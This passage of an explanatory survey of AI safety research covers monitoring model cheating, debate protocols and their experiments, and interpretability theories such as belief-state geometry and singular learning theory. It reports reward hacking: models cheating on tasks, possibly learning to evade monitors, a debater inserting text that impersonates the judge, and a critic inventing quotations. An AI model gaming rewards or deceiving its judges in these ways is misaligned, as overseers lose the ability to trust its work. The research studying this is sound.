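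METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It would worry more if future models seemed to cheat much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In the earlier example, if a monitor catches nine cheats in ten and developers penalize those, half of the passing solutions that appear honest are undetected cheats. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to check which solutions were honest without relying on the monitor, and do so at several stages of training. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle the matter, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

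## Debate as a method of supervising stronger systems

METR could see GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but a judge may miss subtler flaws in work she could not have done herself. To help the judge, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two copies of a model argue about an answer and a person or a weaker model decide which of them won. Each copy earns reward only by winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The paper included a theorem, but experiments with people soon showed that one of the theorem's assumptions mattered more than it had seemed. Theorists have since proved new theorems to replace the original.

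### The game and its theorem

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge then picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers need the debates only for training. Afterwards, a user can take the model's opening answer.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge may change her mind at every step, but she only has to be right at the end, when one side has no reply. This produces true answers only if, as Irving and colleagues put it in their central claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

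Their theorem makes this precise for an idealised judge, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It states that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. Most theorists believe it is far larger than the class of questions whose answers a fast algorithm can check unaided. The proof takes two lines, because complexity theorists already knew that any question in PSPACE can be written in the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, such that a quick check succeeds". If Alice makes the "there is" moves and Bob makes the replies, Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes.

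Counting prime numbers shows why the judge needs to do so little work. Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but there are six.

1. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range. She says four for 1–8, which is right, and three for 9–16, which is wrong. Bob points to 9–16.
2. She says one for 9–12 and two for 13–16. Bob points to 13–16.
3. She says one for 13–14 and one for 15–16. Bob points to 15–16.
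4. She now has to name a prime, and says 15. The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only adds up small numbers and tests one number at the end. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a trillion numbers takes about 40 rounds. If Alice had said six, Bob would have had no error to point out.

Applying this to real models requires several assumptions. The debaters must play optimally, however much computation that takes, and training must find and preserve optimal play. Honesty must also be the winning strategy in debates about more than arithmetic. The judge must answer the small final question reliably, even if she dislikes the conclusion it supports. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies and raised most of these concerns. For example, both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a dishonest opponent.

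### A judge who sees six pixels

Their first experiment used the handwritten digits of MNIST. The judge was a small network trained to recognise a digit from six of its nonzero pixels, chosen at random, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, up to six in all. Both players chose pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game, with full access to the judge, and neither was a trained network.

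The true digit won 88.9 per cent of the time, counting a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. These figures depend on the liar committing to one false digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer in response to the pixels already shown, accuracy was 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

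Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they used extra knowledge as a substitute for superior ability. Most AI systems were then weaker than people, so the researchers let the debaters see a picture that the judge could not. The debaters' statements were actual pixels from the picture, so every statement was true and a player could mislead only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

### Obfuscated arguments

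In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people in all the roles, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The team wanted judges to be able to get correct answers from experts in subjects the judges did not know. The questions were physics puzzles that confuse most people. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one.

Free-form debates went badly because the dishonest debater could dodge a question or call it ambiguous. The researchers responded with stricter rules. One rule lets a debater question a copy of her opponent saved earlier in the debate, who doesn't know how the debate has gone since, and quote any inconsistency to the judge.

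The rules left one problem unsolved, which Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many steps, nearly all of them true, so that both sides know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but if the honest debater could say which for every X, she could factor the number.

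Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. But as far as they could tell, they could build arguments of the same kind for every physics question they were studying, and these looked no different from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, says that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Before long, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove anything.

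An honest argument and a dishonest one can look the same to the judge. Suppose each debater presents an argument of 1,000 steps, and the dishonest argument has a single false step. A judge who checks ten random steps in each argument will find the false step 1 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, she sees only correct steps from both debaters, while each insists that the other must have made a mistake somewhere.

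None of this contradicts the 2018 theorem, because an optimal debater would factor the number and win. The experiments undermined the assumption that real debaters come close enough to optimal play. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computation, we can essentially trust only what they could have justified by writing out a complete argument for someone to check. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play could be intractable, but the experiments showed that people could create such situations whenever they wanted, in ordinary language.

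### New rules for limited debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by giving up the repeated splitting. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, the other points to a step that looks wrong, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater can always win with a modest amount of computation, even against a far more powerful liar.

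The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. For a large change to a computer program, that would mean explaining every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

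*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the splitting but gave the debaters different roles. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find a flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

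Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that each range contains no factors. Bob replies that exactly one of the ten assertions is false, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice can't tell either, the best she can do is pick one and say that 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. An obfuscated argument no longer gives a debater an advantage, because she can't find its flaw any better than her opponent can.

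By the theorem, Alice can secure a positive payoff against any Bob if she is right and can split her claim into subclaims that she can answer and that meet a condition called stability. If she is wrong, some Bob using not too much more computation than she does can keep her average payoff close to zero, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. When stability fails, the protocol is therefore less useful but not less safe, because it rejects some true claims but does not accept false ones.

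The first version of this theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses the overall probability of each subclaim. The paper's last three authors found and repaired the error without needing an experiment, but the error shows that even specialists can't assume a proof is correct.

### What stability excludes

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, no matter how the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each supportive study has a probability of 1/4 of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4,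 whether there are 60 studies or 6,000.

A mathematical proof is much more delicate, because one bad step ruins it. If we split a proof into two halves and put an error in one at random, each half is wrong with probability 1/2 and the conclusion fails for certain, so ρ is 2. This is lower than 4, but the factor applies again at every level of splitting. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. A proof of about a million steps takes 20 levels, so the guarantee is 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1.

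If every claim in an argument instead rests on nine pieces of evidence, six of them in favour, then ρ is 3, and six levels cover about half a million pieces of evidence with a guarantee of 1/2,187. So the protocol suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, as in much of science and law, but works poorly for long chains of reasoning in which everything depends on everything else. Some true claims may have only arguments of that kind, and an honest debater defending them would lose.

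These numbers also matter for training. To guarantee that Alice answers correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, the theorem requires both debaters to come within 0.01/ρ^(d+1) of their best possible payoffs. That is about five millionths for the argument from evidence and five billionths for the proof. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 134 million for nine. Weaker requirements may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that.

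A separate line of theory concerns the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this by the number of bits of the transcript that the judge has to inspect, and finds that very few are enough even for complex questions.

### Judges who cannot read the passage

Language models eventually became good enough to debate in words. Most early tests used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges one or two rounds of argument written by people, but the judges did not become significantly more accurate.

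In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues ran longer debates between people who could read the whole passage, while the judges saw only the parts they quoted. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Judges were right after 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

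Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in 2024. With debate, weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent for judges who had neither the passage nor any help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. Under consultancy, however, judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, so their accuracy fell, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains.

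Consultancy is a weak baseline, though. The experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the sessions, so a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right exactly half the time. A real assistant would choose its own answer and often be correct.

Withholding a passage from the judge only partly resembles a gap in ability. It does make her rely on what the debaters choose to show her, but she could settle most of these questions by reading the passage. Somebody who supervises a much more capable system may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. The passage also makes lies easy to refute, since an honest debater can look up the sentence that contradicts her opponent. Obfuscated arguments are troublesome because the honest debater can't readily point to any such sentence. Withholding a passage therefore leaves out the difficulty that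 led theorists to change the protocol.

### Judges who can see everything

Debate gave weaker results when researchers stopped hiding information from the judge. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weak models judging stronger ones. Debate still beat consultancy, by a smaller margin, but did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

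*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole task. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic present, so no model had to argue for an answer it had judged false. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

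| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
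| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

A bigger gap in ability did not reliably bring a bigger gain. The smaller Qwen pair had a 13-point gap and gained nothing, while the larger pair gained a lot with a gap of under nine points. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. With gpt-oss, among the correct verdicts reviewed, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent under consultancy but in only 16 to 31 per cent once a critic had spoken. The researchers note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

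The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and leaving out the later rebuttals changed few verdicts. This is encouraging for supervision with limited resources, but the experiment provides little evidence about the theorems, whose power comes from following an argument through many rounds.

Researchers have also tested human judges on questions outside their expertise. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that reading an AI debate about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. AI judges that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people.

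Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 participants, asking people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

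The human result is encouraging but modest. These judges ended less than eight points above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could easily be luck. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, an increase that was far from statistically significant, though Carro and colleagues say it shows that the benefit carried over. Their best human result came from combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

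### Training with debate

All these experiments used debate to help a judge, whereas the original proposal was to train models with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this on hard mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote a solution as Alice and a short critique as Bob. A weaker model, Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against her. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure what was happening.

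Without Bob, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30 per cent of the way through training she was doing so about 90 per cent of the time. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held up.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
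| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45 per cent of what the developers lost by not using the right answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without right answers doesn't know when to stop training. But debate used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so slower training could explain some of the delay in hacking.

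Other findings fit the theory less well. Without a word limit, Bob wrote at length and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues now think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations, and giving Alice an extra round to reply helped the judge considerably. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add nothing. The results may differ because training had taught Bob to bluff.

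They also tested something close to the central claim of 2018 by rewarding Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whichever side it favoured. Bob could learn to recognise the truth, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge of it. In related work on easier problems, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training with debate made solutions more accurate, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

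Using a weaker model as the judge is closer to a real difference in ability than hiding a passage from the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two models still have similar designs and training data, and a person judging a superhuman system may make different mistakes than a weaker model would. If developers start using each generation of models to supervise the next, these experiments will more closely resemble real supervision.

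### What the safety case would still need

UK AISI's safety case sketch assumes that the reward is trustworthy, that training converges on good play, that the model explores enough, and that obfuscated arguments do not undermine the result. Experiments so far have mostly tested the assumption about the reward, and mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The theorems treat human judgement of the final small claim as correct, but a debater can steer towards whichever small claims people get wrong. To test the reward, experimenters would therefore have to let debaters train against human judges, or good imitations of them, and measure the errors that remain, not just the improvement over a baseline. Larger juries might help, but in Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, minority members who had the right answer gave it up more often than mistaken minority members adopted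 it.

The worry about exploration is that a model with its own goals might avoid trying the moves that training would reinforce. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the instruction. They call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a learned disposition. A harder test would be to train a model to sabotage certain tasks, and then see whether debate removes the habit on tasks that the debates did not cover.

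None of the experiments described here used prover-estimator debate, so its assumptions remain untested. Researchers could take questions with known answers, have a model break its arguments into subclaims, and estimate ρ by changing the answers to some subclaims and seeing how often the conclusion changes. They could also plant a false step that the debaters cannot find and check whether a trained estimator gives sensible probabilities. If most arguments for useful conclusions were unstable, the protocol would be safe but would reject much of the work people want from advanced AI.

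## Predictions about what forms inside a trained network

A judge in a debate sees only what the models write, not how they computed it. Some theorists therefore try to predict what structure training will build inside a network. Computational mechanics describes the information a good predictor must track, and singular learning theory describes how tightly the data constrain a network's weights. Both lead to predictions that researchers can check by measuring real networks.

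When a theorist predicts a pattern before anyone looks inside a network, the measurement can prove her wrong. An explanation she devises after seeing the pattern isn't tested until someone applies it to a new case. Gao and colleagues' curve for over-optimization involved both explanation and prediction, since they fitted it to some results and it then predicted others.

### Why a predictor needs belief states

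A hidden Markov process produces text from states that the reader cannot see. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle.

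A reader who knows the rule but joins partway through has to infer the state from the digits. Her belief state is the list of probabilities that she gives to the hidden states. If η is her belief state, written as a row of numbers, then on seeing token x she should change it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾/(ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The table shows her beliefs about which kind of digit comes next.

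| Digits seen | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random digit next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The odds for the next digit are even in all three rows, but a reader who treated the rows alike would predict the digit after that poorly. To predict as well as possible over the long run, she has to keep track of which of the three belief states she is in.

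This is a theorem for a network that reads one token at a time and carries forward only its internal state. A transformer can also access earlier tokens, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Shai and colleagues treat the extension to transformers as a hypothesis to test.

### A fractal calculated in advance

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state and the centre stands for equal probabilities. Each token moves the point according to its own rule, which squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted region. Ten tokens can form 59,049 different sequences, each of which applies its own series of these rules. Applying the rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies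 of itself. The transition probabilities determine its shape, so anyone can calculate it without looking at a network.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on this process and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The last layer has 64 activations for each token. They used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c that bring Wa + c as close as possible to the correct belief state, where a is the list of activations. The plotted values of Wa + c closely resembled the predicted fractal.

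This map has 195 adjustable numbers, so the picture alone would be weak evidence. When the researchers fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs, it also worked on the other 80 per cent. They then shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the fractal but removed the link between each belief state and its input. A map fitted to the shuffled data put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent at the start of training and became sharper as the loss fell.

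Another process emits two random digits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² (the share of variation a fit accounts for) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The network had kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction, as the theory implies.

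However, the researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers to find this pattern, because no single layer contained it. The theory allows for that but doesn't specify which layers to examine. It also doesn't require a linear map, since Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The theory predicted the pattern's shape, but the researchers learned its location and linear form from the experiment.

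In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) unexpectedly found a second fractal halfway through a one-layer transformer. It did not match the belief states, and they traced it to attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Attention adds up a separate contribution from each token, whereas exact updating interprets each token based on the ones before it. When they rewrote the belief equation to allow only such sums, it reproduced the second fractal.

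The revised equation also determines how fast attention should fade with distance. If the process moves from its current state to each of the other two with probability x, every further step back should multiply the weight on a token by 1 − 3x. When x is 0.15, this factor is 0.55, so a token five steps further back should get about 5 per cent as much weight. The trained network's attention followed this curve closely. The explanation came after the fractal, but the rate is calculated from x rather than fitted to the network, so other researchers can test it with other values of x.

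*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest prediction made beforehand. The researchers ran five processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token with 432 possible values. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track all five jointly, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track each separately. Counting only the dimensions that hold 95 per cent of the variation, the two predictions are 135 and 10. The trained network used 11, and networks wide enough to track the processes jointly gave similar results. When random noise made separate tracking less accurate, networks still learned the ten-dimensional representation first and added dimensions later.

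### How close this comes to natural language

In these experiments the researchers wrote the hidden process themselves. Nobody can write down the process behind English, so nobody can calculate its belief states to compare them with a network's. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that those belief states would need more dimensions than a network has. A language model would have to compress them, and the theory does not yet specify how.

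Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, kept the artificial processes but used ordinary language models. They gave six open models, the largest with about 9 billion weights, prompts of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so the models had almost certainly never seen those. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced one belief state with another, the model's predictions shifted to match the new one, while a random belief state had no such effect.

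This is good evidence that the theory applies to models that people use, though Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well. For most of these processes, the activations also held some of the same information when the letters came from a much simpler process, which inflates the R². The belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and the experiment did not settle whether the rest of it influences later predictions.

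*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) put an artificial variable into readable prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed to a neighbour about every 20 tokens. A new model with 110 million weights, trained only on this text, represented the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Only the difference of 0.08 reflects knowledge of the ring, and most of the score comes from recognising the eight directions.

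Jerpelea also looked for the ring itself by averaging the activations for each direction. The eight averages formed a circle, but this could have been leftover memory of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour. When Jerpelea excluded that memory, the circle no longer appeared in the main dimensions. A more targeted search found a ring in other dimensions, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea chose this search after the simpler one failed, but the comparison with other orders makes luck an unlikely explanation.

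In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, running on ordinary web text, for groups of internal features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, and found 13 candidates. If a group encodes a belief state, its position in the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed at least one version of this test. Levinson reports that none of three randomly assembled groups passed, although a table caption in the paper mentions one that did.

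The control group contained only three random groups, and all three would fail about 23 per cent of the time even if random groups passed as often as the real candidates. Levinson doesn't claim to have confirmed that the shapes are belief states, because ordinary text has no known hidden states to compare them with. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which maps similar structures in language models, covers only numerical data and also leaves the question open for natural language.

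### The learning coefficient

Computational mechanics starts from the training data, while singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the loss and the weights. Near a trained solution, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume V(ε). As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient when it describes the surroundings of one particular solution.

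With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is the length of this interval, 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. A wider range of values of w works almost as well around the flatter minimum, so that minimum is simpler by the theory's measure.

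In the ordinary case, each direction in weight space that the data determine adds 1/2 to the coefficient λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. If the data determine all d weights, λ is d/2. With a loss of (u + v)², only the sum of the two weights matters, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1. A network with a billion weights can therefore have a λ much smaller than half a billion. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ with how far a network can be compressed.

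The coefficient matters in Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible weights and gives more to those that fit the data. After n examples, the region around a solution with average loss L has a probability roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

F = nL + λ ln n.

Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, while an accurate one has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 20. With 1,000 examples, F is about 135 for the crude solution and 228 for the accurate one, so nearly all the probability is on the crude one. With 100,000 examples, the values are about 10,058 and 9,230, and nearly all the probability is on the accurate one. The switch happens at a little over 14,000 examples, and it is abrupt because the probability depends exponentially on F. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect learning in stages, at least from a Bayesian learner that receives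 more and more data.

Theorists can calculate the coefficient exactly in some toy models. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers. One solution arranges five of the inputs as a pentagon and has a coefficient of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon. This solution has a lower loss but fixes three more parameters, so its coefficient is 8.5.

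### Estimating the coefficient and finding stages

For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start from the trained weights w* and draw many nearby sets of weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and β sets how strongly. The second term, with strength γ, keeps the samples close to w*. The usual sampling procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is gradient descent with random noise added to every step. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at w*. If the loss is w² and there is no second term, the samples have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴ the average is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

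In 2024, Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues applied this to small transformers, including a two-layer language model, estimating the coefficient repeatedly during training. Co-author Liam Carroll says the estimates revealed discrete stages in the development of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. The team divided training at the points where the estimates levelled off, then looked for what had changed. The language model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned longer common phrases, and then formed the attention patterns that let it continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the prompt.

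The method could find the stages without information about what the model was learning. But the theory did not predict how many stages there would be, when they would occur or what the model would learn in each. The researchers matched the stages to abilities after seeing the curve. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the validation of this programme as preliminary and the networks as relatively small.

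Researchers have since applied the coefficient and related measures to models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and to a reward model with 9 billion. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that nobody had independently identified a mechanism in these cases to compare with the estimates. They made this comparison for Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights and 154 saved checkpoints from training. They first used interventions, such as removing one component's output, to find which parts of the model match closing brackets to opening ones. Separately, they measured the local geometry of all 144 components.

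If the theory is a guide to mechanism, a component should become more tightly constrained when it starts to matter more to the task. Changes in curvature, the measure of constraint, had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's effect on the task. Much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it does little to identify the components that match brackets. A measure closer to the learning coefficient tracked changes across components in general, but it did not track the continued growth of a bracket-matching component that had already formed.

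Ji and colleagues decided beforehand what would count as agreement and identified the mechanism without using the geometry, so this is a fairer test than matching stages to a curve afterwards. The result supports singular learning theory only in part, because the correlation of 0.51 comes from ordinary curvature, which researchers could measure before the theory existed. The theory is distinctive because it handles minima such as that of w⁴, where the curvature is zero.

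### Gradient descent and sampler settings

The most basic objection is that Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights. *Math for AI safety* acknowledges that the theory is exact only for the Bayesian case. In the discussion of Joar Skalse's 2023 essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a defender granted that some arguments about ordinary practice rest on an assumed relation between the two. He still thought the theory had resolved the main mystery, and he hoped others would fill in the gaps. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that critics want a theory of finite data and ordinary deep learning, and that singular learning theory is currently a theory of something else.

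A better reply is that the local coefficient describes the loss around the weights training reached, however it reached them. This justifies using the coefficient as a measurement, but not concluding that gradient descent will tend toward the solution with the lower coefficient. The Bayesian theorem is only suggestive evidence for that conclusion.

The theorems also concern the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical post, argues that the errors may be enormous for large networks with finite data, and that the flatness must be exact for the limit to hold. For example, if the loss is w⁴ + 0.000001w², the second term is negligible until w shrinks to about a thousandth, where the loss is about 10⁻¹². At any loss an engineer could measure, the minimum behaves as though λ were 1/4, but the exact coefficient is 1/2. Estimates made at a realistic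 scale may therefore be more useful than the exact coefficient, but the theorems don't directly apply to them.

Sampler settings cause a related problem. Ji and colleagues give a formula for directions with ordinary curvature μ, each of which contributes

½ · sμ/(1 + sμ)

to the estimate, where s combines the weight on the loss with the looseness of the tether. A direction with a curvature of 0.001 contributes 0.05 when s is 100 and 0.45 when s is 10,000. It counts as almost free under one setting and almost fully pinned down under the other, although the network is the same.

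In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that samples with a standard tether moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a tether strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the tether. To address this, they confined the samples to the region where the predictions stay the same and computed the contribution of curvature separately. Keeping the settings fixed may be enough for comparisons over time, since a jump in the estimate can be informative even if its value is not. But a researcher would still have to check that the jump appears under other reasonable settings.

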